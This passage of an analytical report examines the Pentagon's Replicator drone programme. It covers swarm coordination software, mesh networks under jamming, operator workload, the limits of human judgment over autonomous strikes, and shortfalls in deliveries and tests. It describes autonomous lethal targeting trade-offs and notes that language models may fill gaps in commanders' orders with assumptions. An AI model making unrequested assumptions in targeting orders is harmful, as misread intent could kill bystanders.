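If drone C fails just after launch, while the times in the table still hold, the software offers area 3 to the remaining drones. A would need nine minutes to get there and B eight, so B gets the job. But B already has area 1, so the software must decide which area B should search first. If area 3 is more urgent, B can go there directly and leave area 1 to A, which is four minutes from area 1 but also has area 2 to search. The software can't make this decision from travel times alone, so a system like ACT needs priorities from its users.

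L3Harris has described a similar process for its AMORPHOUS software. Company executive Jon Rambeau told Munoz in *L3Harris' AMORPHOUS software targets drone swarm C2 capability* that an order would go to the swarm, and its members would exchange messages to decide how to carry it out. He said that if one dropped out, the others would arrange to fill the gap. The article does not link AMORPHOUS to the ACT contract.

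In Rambeau's account, the drones do at least part of the calculation themselves. A central computer could instead collect all the travel times and issue every assignment. It could easily find the 13-minute answer, but a drone that lost contact with it would receive no new instructions. Drones that calculate among themselves can continue without the central computer, provided they can still reach one another and agree on the result.

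### When the link breaks

In the example, A and B could safely divide C's work because C really had failed. Now suppose C is flying normally but a jammer has cut its radio link. A and B receive nothing from C, just as if it had been shot down, so their software gives area 3 to B. C still has its original order and keeps searching area 3, so two drones search the same area while area 1 still needs searching.

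This mistake wastes a few minutes during a search, but during an attack it could lead two groups of loitering munitions to strike the same vessel while another escapes.

The software could wait before reassigning the area, but if it waits ten minutes and C has crashed, nobody searches area 3 during that time. If it waits only one minute, any brief interruption may lead to duplicated work. Better programming on A and B cannot remove both risks, because without a link to C they cannot tell whether it has crashed or only lost contact. Designers must choose which error to risk, and the choice may differ between a search and a strike.

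When the link is restored, the two groups have different lists of which drone is doing what, and they need a rule for combining the lists. The rule might leave area 3 with whichever drone has already searched more of it. Until the groups have exchanged lists and applied the rule, they may keep acting on conflicting orders.

ACT therefore depended on ORIENT. A second route for messages, through a satellite or another drone, can keep the group together when the first fails. If each of two routes is unavailable 20 per cent of the time, and their failures are unrelated, both are unavailable only 4 per cent of the time:

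0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04

These figures are assumed, and an enemy would try to make the routes fail at the same time. One jammer may block two radios on neighbouring frequencies. A satellite link and a short-range radio are less likely to fail together, so the variety of routes matters as well as their number.

### What ORIENT was meant to supply

DIU designed ORIENT to meet the US Navy's Pacific Fleet's need to stay connected to hundreds or thousands of uncrewed systems across great distances at sea, according to DiNardo (2024) in *DIU seeks unmanned solutions to solve swarming network challenges at sea*. Defense Daily reported that DIU requested links that operators could use to redirect different types of drone mid-mission. DIU wanted machines to join and leave the network automatically, and it ruled out proprietary interfaces, which would have tied the network to one company's equipment.

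The features DIU wanted included a mesh network, in which each machine can pass on messages for its neighbours, so a drone that cannot reach the operator directly can send its message through two or three others. Long-distance links, such as satellites, connect this local network to a distant ship or headquarters. DIU also asked for equipment in various sizes, weights and power levels, since a small scout drone cannot carry everything that fits on a boat. The boat could carry the larger satellite terminal and pass messages on to the scouts.

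Capacity is another constraint, because DIU expected the machines to operate with little bandwidth. Suppose 1,000 drones each send a live video stream at 2 megabits per second. Together they need 2,000 megabits per second. If each instead sends a 100-byte status report every second, the total is:

1,000 drones × 100 bytes × 8 bits = 800,000 bits per second

This is 0.8 megabits per second, or one 2,500th of the video traffic. The figures are again assumed and leave out the overhead of a real network. The difference is why it helps if a drone can recognise a boat itself and send only the boat's position and type. ORIENT alone could not make up for drones that needed constant video links to their operators.

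DIU also wanted the network to send updated commands by one-way broadcast, according to ExecutiveGov's *DIU Issues Commercial Solutions Opening for UxV Networking Tools*. A broadcast can reach many drones at once, including those that cannot transmit, but the sender gets no confirmation. If an operator broadcasts an order to abandon area 3, the operator cannot tell whether a silent drone has received it or is still following the old order.

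Viasat, a satellite communications company, has given the clearest account of its part. Viasat (2024) says it would supply Multi-Domain Uncrewed Secure Integrated Communications (MUSIC), a version of its existing network software, which sends traffic over several kinds of link and switches between them. Drones from different makers can share information and receive commands over the resulting mesh network.

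Aalyria's product, Spacetime, has a similar purpose. Aalyria (2024) says the software would connect long-distance communications to local mesh networks. It manages radio channels and points steerable antennas as the machines carrying them move, and the company claims it can also reduce the effects of jamming. Viasat's and Aalyria's products both manage how messages travel through a network, but the companies' announcements do not explain how the products would work together.

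The other two companies' published material does not make clear what they did for ORIENT, but their earlier work suggests why DIU was interested. According to a small-business research award listed by inknowvation, Higher Ground had built a phone accessory for sending messages by satellite and had proposed a drone that would act as a satellite hotspot for users below it, over about 20 square miles. IoT/AI makes communications nodes for uncrewed vehicles, according to MTEC's company profile, *IoT AI*. The company claims in *Our Technology* that its mesh network repairs itself after a failure and can grow from two nodes to more than ten thousand. These products and proposals may differ from what the companies contributed to ORIENT.

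### What the companies have demonstrated

The Pentagon sometimes described the software as though it already worked. On November 14, 2024, six days before DIU named the winners, it announced that "integrated enablers", its term for this software, "are enhancing" the ability of Replicator systems to collaborate. Kumar was more careful that month, saying that DIU was "going to demonstrate" the software with other Replicator systems in several domains and would test the connections as the products matured.

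There is little public evidence of what followed. The demonstrations that Anduril listed when it won its ACT contract had all taken place earlier. The company says Lattice connected more than a dozen uncrewed systems and data feeds at a Pacific Fleet exercise called Integrated Battle Problem 24.1. At an Army event, EDGE23, one soldier used it to manage several uncrewed aircraft that found and destroyed a surface-to-air missile site. Both tests involved teams of machines, but far fewer than the thousands in Anduril's announcement. The company also said it had connected Lattice to hundreds of assets at hundreds of locations, but that is a total across many installations and does not show that hundreds of machines had ever worked together on one task.

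Viasat's main example also came before the ORIENT awards. In October 2024 the company joined American, British and Australian forces in Australia for an exercise called Autonomous Warrior 24. MUSIC connected underwater vehicles, uncrewed boats and high-altitude aircraft through commercial satellites, mobile-phone networks and radios, according to Viasat's *A catalyst for modern mission connection* (2025). This is good evidence that the product could connect different types of vehicles over different links. Viasat did not report how many vehicles took part or how well the network withstood jamming, the figures that would matter most for Replicator.

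L3Harris has made the largest claim about how many systems its software can coordinate. Rambeau told Janes that AMORPHOUS could handle "into the thousands", but the company was still developing it and he did not cite a test at that scale. In August 2025, David Jeans of Reuters wrote that DIU had paused an L3Harris software contract worth nearly $20 million after problems in tests of uncrewed boats, though the article did not identify this as the ACT contract.

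Swarm Aero has published the most detailed results since the awards. Swarm Aero (2026) reported that one operator used Legion to direct different air and sea machines during a Navy exercise at Key West, Florida, that spring. The company says it connected new machines in hours or days, completed every step from finding a target to assessing the damage, and hit with all three live shots. AIN's *U.S. Navy Evaluates Swarm Aero's Command and Control Software* (2026) confirms the setting but relies largely on the company for its account of the performance.

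The scale of that test is uncertain. Swarm Aero's chief executive spoke of "dozens" of different machines on a mission at once, while the company's list of results includes seven platforms and dozens of sensors. Both statements could be true, since the seven may be types rather than individual machines. Three hits are also too few to establish reliability, because a system that hit only half its targets would still hit three out of three in one test out of eight. Swarm Aero also claims on its website that one operator can control dozens of machines, which would be a substantial achievement but well short of ACT's hundreds or thousands.

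Swarm Aero and the coverage of the Navy exercise do not describe Legion's performance at Key West as a delivery under ACT. The accounts from Anduril, L3Harris, Viasat and Aalyria also do not report that a military unit had received their software under an ACT or ORIENT contract. DIU may have run tests in secret, so the projects may still have delivered something. But the companies' published demonstrations are not enough to establish whether Replicator's drones ever worked together as DIU intended.

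The Pentagon was still looking for part of this software in January 2026, when DIU (2026) announced that it, the Navy and another Pentagon group, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, would award up to $100 million for an "orchestrator" to turn a commander's spoken or written intent into tasks for many kinds of machine. This contest emphasized plain language more than ACT had, but ACT had already asked for an interface to manage hundreds of vehicles. The Pentagon would have had little reason to pay for new prototypes if one of ACT's suppliers had already delivered a system that worked across the fleet.

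## How people were expected to command thousands of drones

The military normally sets out who will use a new weapon, and how, in a document called a concept of operations. Kumar told the Brookings Institution audience that the regional commands took the lead in writing Replicator's. No full version is public, so outsiders have to infer the plan from officials' remarks, DIU's requests to industry and the companies' descriptions of their products.

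These sources point to three ways of commanding drones. Under one-to-one control, each drone has its own operator, who steers or watches it for the whole mission. Under supervision, one operator oversees several drones that can operate on their own for a while, and steps in when one needs help or permission. Under collective-level command, a person gives a group of drones a goal and limits, and software works out which drone does what.

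### Which model the sources imply

DIU wanted to stop relying on a separate operator for each drone. Ukrainian units operate drones one at a time, but American commanders "can't spare troops" to do the same, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026). Hicks had also asked for machines that would keep working as a group when an enemy cut their communications, which is impossible if each one depends on a remote pilot.

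Even so, many of the first drones troops received probably had one operator each. Allen described an Army brigade that had Switchblades, Ghost-Xs and C-100s by about May 2025, when ACT's software was still a prototype. Three companies make these drones, and Allen did not mention any common system for directing them.

Anduril's demonstration at EDGE23, in which one soldier managed several aircraft, was closer to supervision. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Autonomous Low Profile Vessel (ALPV)*, a 2026 request to industry, later described that model in detail for a cargo boat outside Replicator. It called for one person to control several boats, change their routes during a voyage and hand them over to another operator. The boats would cross open water by themselves, and a person could steer by remote control at the start and end of the trip, the parts that software handles worst.

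ACT was meant to coordinate hundreds or thousands of machines, which implies that people would command them as a group. L3Harris's AMORPHOUS software, which may or may not be part of ACT, would let a single operator control a swarm of that size, according to Shephard Media's *DARPA seeks proposals for third swarm sprint*. But ExecutiveGov reported that DIU also wanted ACT's users to be able to work with live data from individual vehicles. DIU may have expected users to command the group most of the time and supervise particular machines when something went wrong.

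The fullest description from the Replicator period is of the uncrewed boats. sUAS News' *Production-Ready, Inexpensive, Maritime Expeditionary (PRIME) Small Unmanned Surface Vehicle (sUSV)* (2024) reprinted DIU's request for boats that could travel hundreds of miles, wait in an assigned area and then sprint to intercept a vessel trying to escape. A person would set the route and the area, and the boats would coordinate the chase among themselves, adjusting when the vessel turned sharply or a boat was lost. This amounts to collective-level command, although DIU did not use the term.

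### How many people a thousand drones need

Under one-to-one control, 1,000 drones in use at the same time need 1,000 operators, plus others to relieve them. Researchers who study how people control robots have a simple formula for the saving from supervision. It gives the "fan-out", the number of machines that one person can handle:

FO = NT ÷ IT + 1

NT, or neglect time, is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention. IT, or interaction time, is how long the operator needs to check on it and give it new instructions. If a drone can work alone for 10 minutes and each interaction takes 30 seconds, the result is:

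10 ÷ 0.5 + 1 = 21 drones per operator

The operator spends 30 seconds on one drone and then has 10 minutes for 20 others before the first needs attention again. At that rate, 1,000 drones need 48 operators:

1,000 ÷ 21 ≈ 47.6

The two times are assumptions, since the Pentagon has not published real ones for Replicator's drones, and changing them makes a large difference:

| Time a drone can work alone | Time per interaction | Drones per operator | Operators for 1,000 drones |
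|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 30 seconds | 5 | 200 |
| 10 minutes | 1 minute | 11 | 91 |
| 10 minutes | 30 seconds | 21 | 48 |
| 60 minutes | 30 seconds | 121 | 9 |

A large headquarters could find 48 operators. That might be enough to supervise a force of this size if the drones can work alone for long enough, but one-to-one control would take too many people.

The formula is optimistic because it assumes that operators never rest, that they grasp each drone's situation immediately, and that drones need help one at a time. If operators have to keep half their time free for surprises, each can handle only 10 drones, and 1,000 drones need 100 people. Working around the clock in three shifts would triple that number. The formula also treats the drones as independent, but redirecting one drone in a group may change what its neighbours should do. It also assumes that the operator can always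 communicate with every drone.

Attacks add another demand on people's time. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 drones each ask for permission to strike within the same 10 minutes, and each decision takes 30 seconds:

50 × 30 seconds = 1,500 seconds = 25 minutes of attention

25 ÷ 10 = 2.5 people

That means at least three people who do nothing else. They can keep up if the requests are spread evenly over the 10 minutes. But if all 50 drones reach an enemy convoy together, one of the three has 17 decisions to make, and the last drone in that person's queue waits eight and a half minutes for an answer, about a fifth of a Switchblade 600's maximum flight time. To answer every request within a minute, the unit would need 25 people.

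Software could shorten the queue by grouping the requests. If one person approved five batches of ten targets and spent two minutes on each batch, they would finish in 10 minutes but have 12 seconds to consider each target instead of 30. This saves time only by having the person look at each target less carefully, unless the targets in a batch are so alike that one decision covers them all.

Collective-level command involves a similar trade-off across the whole mission. If the 1,000 drones form 20 groups of 50, one person can command them all, provided a group needs no more attention than a single drone. A group probably needs more, because understanding what 50 drones are doing takes longer than checking on one. If each interaction with a group takes five minutes and the group can work alone for 10, the fan-out is three groups, or 150 drones, and the force needs seven people. The number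 of people then depends mainly on how quickly a commander can understand a group and instruct it. Strachan's *Team Players*, a February 2026 article on commanding machines by speech, likewise describes people's mental capacity, more than their access to data, as the limiting factor for large uncrewed forces.

### What the commander would decide

The Pentagon's clearest public statement about commanding drones as a group came after Replicator's deadline, in the January 2026 "orchestrator" contest. One of the contest's sponsors, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, was continuing some of Replicator's work. The contest's terms are good evidence of where that work was heading, but only indirect evidence of what Hicks and DIU planned in 2023.

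Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directed the group, said in DIU's announcement that people should be able to give orders in plain language, stating "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". A commander might, for example, tell drones to attack landing craft in a marked stretch of water between four and five in the morning, starting with the largest and staying five miles from a port. The commander chooses the goal, area, time and permitted kind of target, and can recall the drones as long as the link works.

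Software chooses the rest, including the search pattern, the drone that strikes each vessel and the replacement for any drone that fails. Unless the commander has picked out individual vessels, software also has to judge which ones are landing craft. Mistakes in this judgment are more serious than mistakes in route planning, because they could sink a ferry rather than just waste fuel.

DIU's guidance to the competing companies included sample orders, some of which appear in Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026). One puts five numbered craft into a diagonal formation, which is still fairly close supervision. Another has a group hold its position, save battery power and wait, "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". A person sets that line, but software has to recognise the threat. The order doesn't include what the group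 should do after the threat crosses, so that would have to come from an earlier instruction or a built-in default.

Strachan quotes a third order from DIU: "Shadow that vessel at twenty kilometers and avoid radar exposure." If the vessel sails into enemy radar coverage, the drones can't obey both parts. A human crew would probably use its knowledge of the mission to decide which part mattered more. A commander of drones needs to state the priority beforehand or be available to answer a question.

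NextGen Defense reported that DIU required swarms to stay within limits clearly defined by the human operator. An unsigned article, AI Spectrum India's *The US Defence announces 100M prize for AI orchastrator*, adds that the software had to choose actions from "platform playbooks" and keep logs that people could review later. If that is right, a playbook could stop the software from inventing a manoeuvre that nobody had approved. The logs would help investigators find out why a strike went wrong, but would not prevent it.

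An operator can command drones as a group and still choose individual targets. On January 8, 2026, a Pentagon experiment called Swarm Forge used one leader drone and three attack drones to hit three simulated tanks almost simultaneously. In the Pentagon's video, a narrator said the leader would "identify what needs to be hit". Auterion, the company whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the software. Both accounts can be true if the leader only located tanks the operator had already chosen. If the leader chose the targets itself, the operator had a much smaller role.

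Three tanks are also few enough for one person to consider separately. Companies needed at least four aircraft to take part in Swarm Forge, according to the solicitation on Tradewinds, a website the Pentagon uses to find AI suppliers. The solicitation asked for "end-to-end autonomous completion" of missions that include finding and attacking a target, but it also called for "meaningful human command", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Seeks Proposals for Autonomous Drone Swarm Initiative*. A mission could fit both descriptions if a person approved the target first. But with the thousands of drones Replicator promised, approving each target separately would bring back the queue of 50 requests.

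### When the commander can't reach the group

Commanders need communications to recall a group, and an enemy will try to cut them. DIU wanted the PRIME boats to "safely continue the mission" if they lost contact with their control station. It also hoped the boats could adjust their own radio emissions near certain ships and aircraft to avoid detection. A boat might therefore turn off its own transmissions when its commander most wanted to know what it was doing.

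The orchestrator, too, had to work with an intermittent connection. According to the guidance quoted by Breaking Defense, it also had to show operators realistically whether they could communicate with the machines, "preventing false assumptions of control". Suppose a map shows 200 drones, but 60 last reported nine minutes ago. If all 200 symbols look alike, an operator who sends a recall order may assume every drone is turning back. A better display would mark the 60 as out of contact and show which drones had confirmed the order.

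A display can't restore control, however, so the drones have to store the commander's limits on board. A drone can carry a map of places it must not enter and a time after which it may no longer attack. Designers can also separate permission to move from permission to strike. For example, a boat that loses contact might keep following a ship but hold its fire until contact is restored.

This last rule is safer for bystanders, but it lets the enemy stop an attack by jamming the link. If the permission to strike survives a lost link, jamming no longer protects the enemy, but nobody can call off the attack after a ceasefire or a mistaken identification. An expiry time is a compromise, and how well it works depends on its length. DIU's request for the PRIME boats covers continuing the mission but does not specify whether that includes using force.

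### Turning speech into orders

Spoken orders would save time for soldiers who need their hands and eyes for other things, but they would also introduce a new source of error. Strachan expects the orchestrator to resemble a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, and points out that such models tend to fill gaps in a request with assumptions. The order "keep the boats away from us" doesn't specify how far away, or whether "the boats" are the enemy's or the group's own, so a model turning it into coordinates would have to fill in both.

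The contest was to move through five phases over six months, from software alone to tests with real vehicles. The published terms went well beyond translating speech. Later phases would cover "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination", according to Manson's February 2026 Bloomberg report, *SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech*.

Manson reported that unnamed defence officials thought generative AI should only translate orders and should not control the drones' behaviour. OpenAI had accepted a similar limit. Its technology was part of a successful bid by Applied Intuition, but only to turn a commander's words into digital instructions. It would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or authorise targets. SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI were expected to work on the whole project. Google left the contest in February, after its entry had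 succeeded. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reported that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

Translating an order is hard to separate from deciding what to do. If a commander tells the drones to stop any "threat", software has to turn that word into something a sensor can recognise, such as a vessel above a certain speed heading towards a friendly ship. The person or software that sets that speed helps decide which vessels the drones will attack. The orchestrator could reduce the risk by showing its interpretation on a map and waiting for the commander to confirm it. This would take time, but the commander would need to do it only once per order rather than once per drone.

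The Pentagon has not published any results showing how well the competing systems handle such orders. On November 19, 2026, more than ten months after it opened a contest planned to last six, it said it would release the results when the contest was complete (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026).

### Whether judgment before launch is enough

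If commanders can't approve every strike, their main chance to exercise judgment is before launch. Allen thought the decision to launch would matter more as machines did more of the work that followed. He gave the example of a drone that can aim for a tank's vulnerable tracks without an expert pilot. A person would still have decided to send it to destroy a tank. Allen was "not particularly worried about Terminators", because Pentagon policy would continue to require human judgment over the use of force.

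A comparison with ordinary weapons supports this view. A commander who fires artillery at a position beyond the horizon usually can't call the shells back, and must judge beforehand whether the target is legitimate and who else might be nearby. The commander of a group of drones is in a similar position if the drones have a narrow task, a small area and a short time limit. The commander still makes the decision to destroy the tanks, even if software chooses which drone hits which tank.

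The comparison is weaker when the group can respond to events the commander did not foresee. DIU wanted the PRIME boats to adapt if their target used "bystander vessels" to block the pursuit. If a commander approved the mission when the sea was empty, the software's response may follow from that order, but no person has weighed the risk of continuing a high-speed chase through fishing boats.

Reassigning munitions to new targets causes a similar problem. Suppose a commander sends 20 munitions against an air-defence site and allows any left over to attack nearby military vehicles. The site turns out to be empty, so the software sends all 20 after vehicles on a road. The order permits every strike, but the commander may have expected only two or three secondary attacks, well away from traffic. Giving the group more freedom to choose targets makes it harder for the commander to foresee at launch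 what it will attack.

Allen said that almost all current AI performs "very poorly in unpredictable situations" outside its training, and that war is full of uncertainty. He concluded that human judgment about using these weapons would become more important. But the same weakness is also a reason not to rely on software for decisions after launch, when the situation may no longer resemble the one the commander assessed.

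The longer a drone waits between launch and attack, the more the ships around it can change. A ship moving at 20 knots travels about 13 nautical miles in 40 minutes, the longest a Switchblade 600 can fly, and 960 in two days. DIU wanted the PRIME boats to wait at sea for several days, by which time the information behind a launch decision would be badly out of date. Judgment before launch is a reasonable safeguard for a short flight into an area that holds only enemy forces, but a boat that waits for days near shipping lanes needs a further check.

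That check is possible if the communications link keeps working. DIU wanted the boats to report the positions of suspicious vessels accurately to a distant operations centre, where a person could confirm the target before an attack. The boats could search and pursue as a group while a person decided whether to strike. This would work best with a few slow-moving targets and worst in a large, sudden battle under jamming, the situation for which planners most wanted swarms.

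*Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023), an Associated Press report published three months after the launch, said that officials insisted people would always be in control. Experts told the agency that faster data processing and communication between machines would inevitably leave people as supervisors. The disagreement is partly about what counts as control, since a supervisor who sets the limits and can stop an attack does have some. How much depends on whether the supervisor has time to notice a mistake and a communications link through which to correct it.

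Kumar did not think the department had worked out by August 2025 where human judgment was appropriate. She listed this among the organisational tasks that would probably take longer than the technology.

### Staffing and training

Drones flown by software still need people on the ground. Soldiers often have to launch, recover and refit each small drone by hand, according to UAS Vision's *Defense Innovation Unit Wants Containerised Autonomous Drone Delivery Systems*. Suppose two soldiers need 10 minutes to prepare and launch a drone. They can launch six an hour, so launching 1,000 within an hour takes 167 pairs, or 334 people. Launch crews could therefore outnumber the operators several times over. In a separate competition, DIU sought to address this with a container that could store and launch many drones automatically.

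The contest's backers hoped that ordinary troops could direct a swarm without specialist training, according to Breaking Defense. This would remove a bottleneck, since Ukraine's most effective small drones have depended on what Allen called "extremely elite pilots". But even with easier controls, a soldier still has to learn when the software is likely to fail. A pilot can feel that a drone is responding badly, whereas someone who gives a spoken order to 50 drones has to know their usual behaviour well enough to notice from a screen that they aren't doing what was intended.

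Buying from many makers adds work, because training, manuals and spare parts become a bigger burden as the number of different systems grows, according to *Gauntlet II*, an Inside Unmanned Systems article on a later Pentagon drone programme. A shared interface would spare operators from learning a new control station for each type of drone, but the people who repair and arm them would still need to know every type.

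Troops also have to work out how to use the drones. The commander of the Army brigade that received Replicator drones had found no modern drones in his unit when he took charge a year earlier. Allen said that exercises showed the drones to be among the brigade's deadliest weapons, but that the commander's staff then spent about an hour going through problems that still needed fixing. The Pentagon has since turned to competitions to spread drone tactics through the force and find talented operators, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon taps USNDA to head its ‘Top Drone’ competitions*.

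Berger argued that the military should sometimes send new systems to its training centres before sending them to units overseas, so that troops would not first encounter them in the field. Planners have to include machines for those centres in the order. Kumar wanted the military to buy enough drones to lose some in training as well. Both ideas would have made Replicator's two-year deadline harder to meet, because every drone used for training was one fewer for a combat unit.

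## What had arrived by August 2025 and why it fell short

The Pentagon has never published the number of drones that Replicator delivered. The best public evidence comes from Allen, who said in August 2025 that hundreds had reached the troops by the time he left that summer. Based on later reporting, the total was probably still below the promised thousands at the end of August.

### What officials said about the count

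On May 23, 2024, Hicks confirmed that the first machines had reached the troops earlier that month, about five months after she approved them. She did not identify the machines or where they had gone, according to Defense Daily's *First Replicator Unmanned Systems Delivered ‘Earlier This Month,’ Hicks Says*. In August she said that the first units had finished training on their new equipment. On January 10, 2025, ten days before leaving office, she said the programme was "on track to meet our stated goal".

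In his *FY26 Written Posture Statement*, the new defense secretary, Pete Hegseth (2025), told the Senate Armed Services Committee on June 18 that Replicator had "made enormous strides toward delivering and fielding multiple thousands of unmanned systems". The next day, The Washington Times (2025) attributed to him the claim that the programme "has fielded thousands". His written statement does not support that claim, because it describes only progress toward fielding thousands.

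Allen gave the first rough number on August 21. He told the Brookings Institution audience that his team had delivered hundreds of drones "at least initially, as of the time that I left", and put thousands more on contract. Some of the coverage made this sound better than it was. *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* (Maher, 2025) omitted Allen's "sort of" from its headline and described the 2023 goal as to "procure" thousands of drones, although Hicks had promised to field them. MeriTalk quoted Allen as saying that "thousands more are rolling off the assembly line". In the transcript, he said that thousands were on contract and that production was continuing, which does not show how quickly the drones were being built.

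Around the deadline, a defence official said in DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* that the department was ensuring the "successful transition of proven Replicator capabilities" to their users, but declined to discuss status, cost or progress. Several other spokespeople provided no update. Sarah Pearson, DIU's commercial engagement director, called Replicator a "prototype effort" that DIU was handing over to the armed services. That is a lower standard than the one Hicks set in 2023, because a prototype succeeds if it shows that a design works, even if it is never built in large numbers.

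The Congressional Research Service wrote that, according to one former defence official, the department had fielded "only hundreds" by summer 2025. Its source is the Brookings Institution event, so the official is almost certainly Allen. But Allen said "delivered", not "fielded", and was describing the situation when he left, a couple of months before the deadline. The Service therefore slightly altered his statement and did not provide a second count. Responsible Statecraft's *DoD promised a 'swarm' of attack drones. We're still waiting* relied on the Service.

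The Wall Street Journal separately reported on September 26, 2025, that Replicator had fallen short of its goal, but it cited unnamed people familiar with the programme and gave no total. In November, The Washington Times (2025) interviewed a dozen people, including officials and executives who had worked on Replicator, and concluded that it "seems to have fielded only hundreds" by the target date. That article also cited the Congressional Research Service, so it is only partly independent of Allen.

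### Ordered, delivered and fielded

People who disagreed about whether Replicator had met its target were partly measuring different things. Hicks had promised fielded systems, meaning systems in the hands of trained units.

| Measure | Public evidence | Compared with the 2023 promise |
|---|---|---|
| On contract | Thousands, according to Allen | Large enough, but an order is not a fielded machine |
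| Delivered | Hundreds by about June 2025; no official figure for the end of August | Too few, unless deliveries rose sharply over the summer |
| Fielded | An Army brigade and some units trained in 2024; no total | Unknown, but no higher than the number delivered |

A sharp rise was possible. Suppose that makers had delivered 999 machines, the most that "hundreds" can mean, in the 13 months from May 2024 to May 2025. Their average rate was then:

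999 ÷ 13 ≈ 77 machines a month

To reach 2,000, the lowest number that fits "multiple thousands", by the end of August, they would have had to deliver:

(2,000 − 999) ÷ 3 ≈ 334 machines a month

That is more than four times the earlier average. If they had delivered only 500 by the end of May, the rate would have had to rise thirteenfold. New production lines speed up, so the calculation does not rule out a late success. But the Pentagon had good reason to announce a success, and the people who spoke to The Wall Street Journal a month later described a shortfall.

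DIU told the Belfer Center researchers that, as of August 2025, it was on track to deliver the quantity it had planned. August was the deadline, so DIU had still not finished delivering in the month it was due to. The planned quantity is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it matches what Hicks promised. The Washington Times found that even some executives whose companies held Replicator contracts did not know the target.

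There is even less evidence of fielding. Allen's best example was the Army brigade that had Replicator drones by about May 2025. He said its commander had been showing them to Hegseth in Poland. Replicator's main purpose was to deter China, and this example does not show that units in the Pacific had the drones they needed by the deadline. The brigade may have taken the drones to Poland for an exercise, however, and its soldiers could presumably use them elsewhere.

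No later count has settled whether industry delivered enough for Replicator by the end of August 2025. Hicks and Sherman wrote in June 2026, "We cannot say for sure; if not, we cannot say why." They thought the department might have reached the goal after August. If so, it still missed the deadline, which was part of the promise.

The Pentagon has been more open about newer purchases. In November 2026 it announced that it had delivered more than 25,000 systems that year to Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026). More than 24,000 were for defence against drones, and the rest included over 1,300 one-way attack drones and more than 100 uncrewed surface and underwater craft. These figures cover a different programme and region, so they can't be used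 to complete Replicator's count, but they do show that the Pentagon can sometimes publish quantities, by broad type, for forces in an active theatre.

### What failed in tests

In a story Reuters published on August 20, 2025, Jeans described two accidents involving uncrewed boats that summer. In July the Navy ran a test off California that was meant to show off the Pentagon's best autonomous boats. One boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second boat hit its side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Saronic had made one of the boats and BlackSea Technologies the other. Reuters obtained videos of the collision.

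A few weeks earlier, in a separate Navy test, a support boat was towing another BlackSea boat when the uncrewed craft suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and its captain fell into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. Four people familiar with the incident confirmed it to Jeans.

The explanation for the accidents comes from one unnamed person with direct knowledge of them, who blamed human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and separate autonomy software. If this is right, the accidents were partly caused by failures in the link between boats and outside software, and Replicator depended on links of this kind. Saronic, BlackSea and the Navy declined to comment on the accidents. A Pentagon spokesperson described the tests as part of a "competitive and iterative approach".

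Jeans did not call either event a Replicator test, but the evidence tying them to the programme is fairly strong. DIU had acquired technology for the tests, and it paused L3Harris's software contract after the collision. The Wall Street Journal later identified BlackSea's boat, the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft, as a Replicator purchase and said the programme had bought hundreds. The day after the Reuters story, Kumar defended Replicator's continuing software tests by saying the department was learning a lot and "blowing up some boats". No official has publicly confirmed that Saronic's boat belonged to the programme.

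In August 2025, another event in California was supposed to showcase technology that Replicator had acquired. Participants told The Wall Street Journal that a BlackSea boat drifted away after its rudder failed and that software on several boats misidentified objects or failed to identify them. A possible problem with the launch tubes delayed an Anduril drone. Other participants considered the exercise a success and the mishaps a normal result of taking risks.

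Some retellings made the problems sound worse. Mezha, a Ukrainian outlet, wrote that drones had failed to launch in California, but the original story described a delay to one Anduril drone. DroneXL's *Pentagon AI Drone Program Faces Major Setbacks* (2025) referred to "widespread technical failures", whereas The Wall Street Journal had called some of the systems unreliable.

The closest thing to a public test result for Replicator's shared software comes from Project Kahuna, a 2024 exercise in the Pacific. Anduril's software connected drones from different makers, but people familiar with the exercise said the drones sometimes struggled to coordinate and carry out tasks when the operator couldn't see them. Anduril won its ACT contract only in November of that year, so the exercise may have used an earlier version of the software.

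The Switchblade 600 also raised doubts, though these came from combat and analysis rather than a Replicator test. The Wall Street Journal reported that the drone had struggled in Ukraine and that an Army intelligence centre considered it vulnerable to jamming. AeroVironment said it had since greatly improved the drone. According to the newspaper's sources, the Army declined to buy the newer models for Replicator because waiting for them would have caused delays. If so, the deadline led the Army to accept a weaker weapon. Drones that stop working under jamming would count towards Replicator's total but do little to help defend Taiwan.

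Responsible Statecraft also mentioned drone prototypes that crashed, missed their targets or failed to launch in Alaska that summer, but it did not identify them as Replicator drones. Those failures may be evidence about the American drone industry, but they should not count against the programme.

These accounts are good evidence that some machines and software were not ready for combat in the summer of 2025, but none gives a failure rate, so they don't show how the whole fleet performed. One collision in 500 runs might be acceptable at that stage of development, but one in five would be alarming.

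### Why so few arrived on time

Critics and defenders largely agree that some of the machines were unfinished when the Pentagon chose them. The Wall Street Journal reported that of about a dozen systems acquired for Replicator, three were incomplete or existed only as a concept. Kumar, a former leader of the programme, said publicly that DIU had made some bets on new products that did not achieve everything they needed to in two years. Her admission makes this the best-supported cause, but it can't explain the whole shortfall because about nine systems were further along.

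People disagree about who was responsible for those choices. The Wall Street Journal's sources blamed the armed services, whose officers pushed for certain machines without fully understanding their limits. Some of The Washington Times's sources blamed DIU for preferring new companies whose products were still prototypes. Each complaint may be true of different machines, since the services nominated most of the candidates and DIU ran its own competitions.

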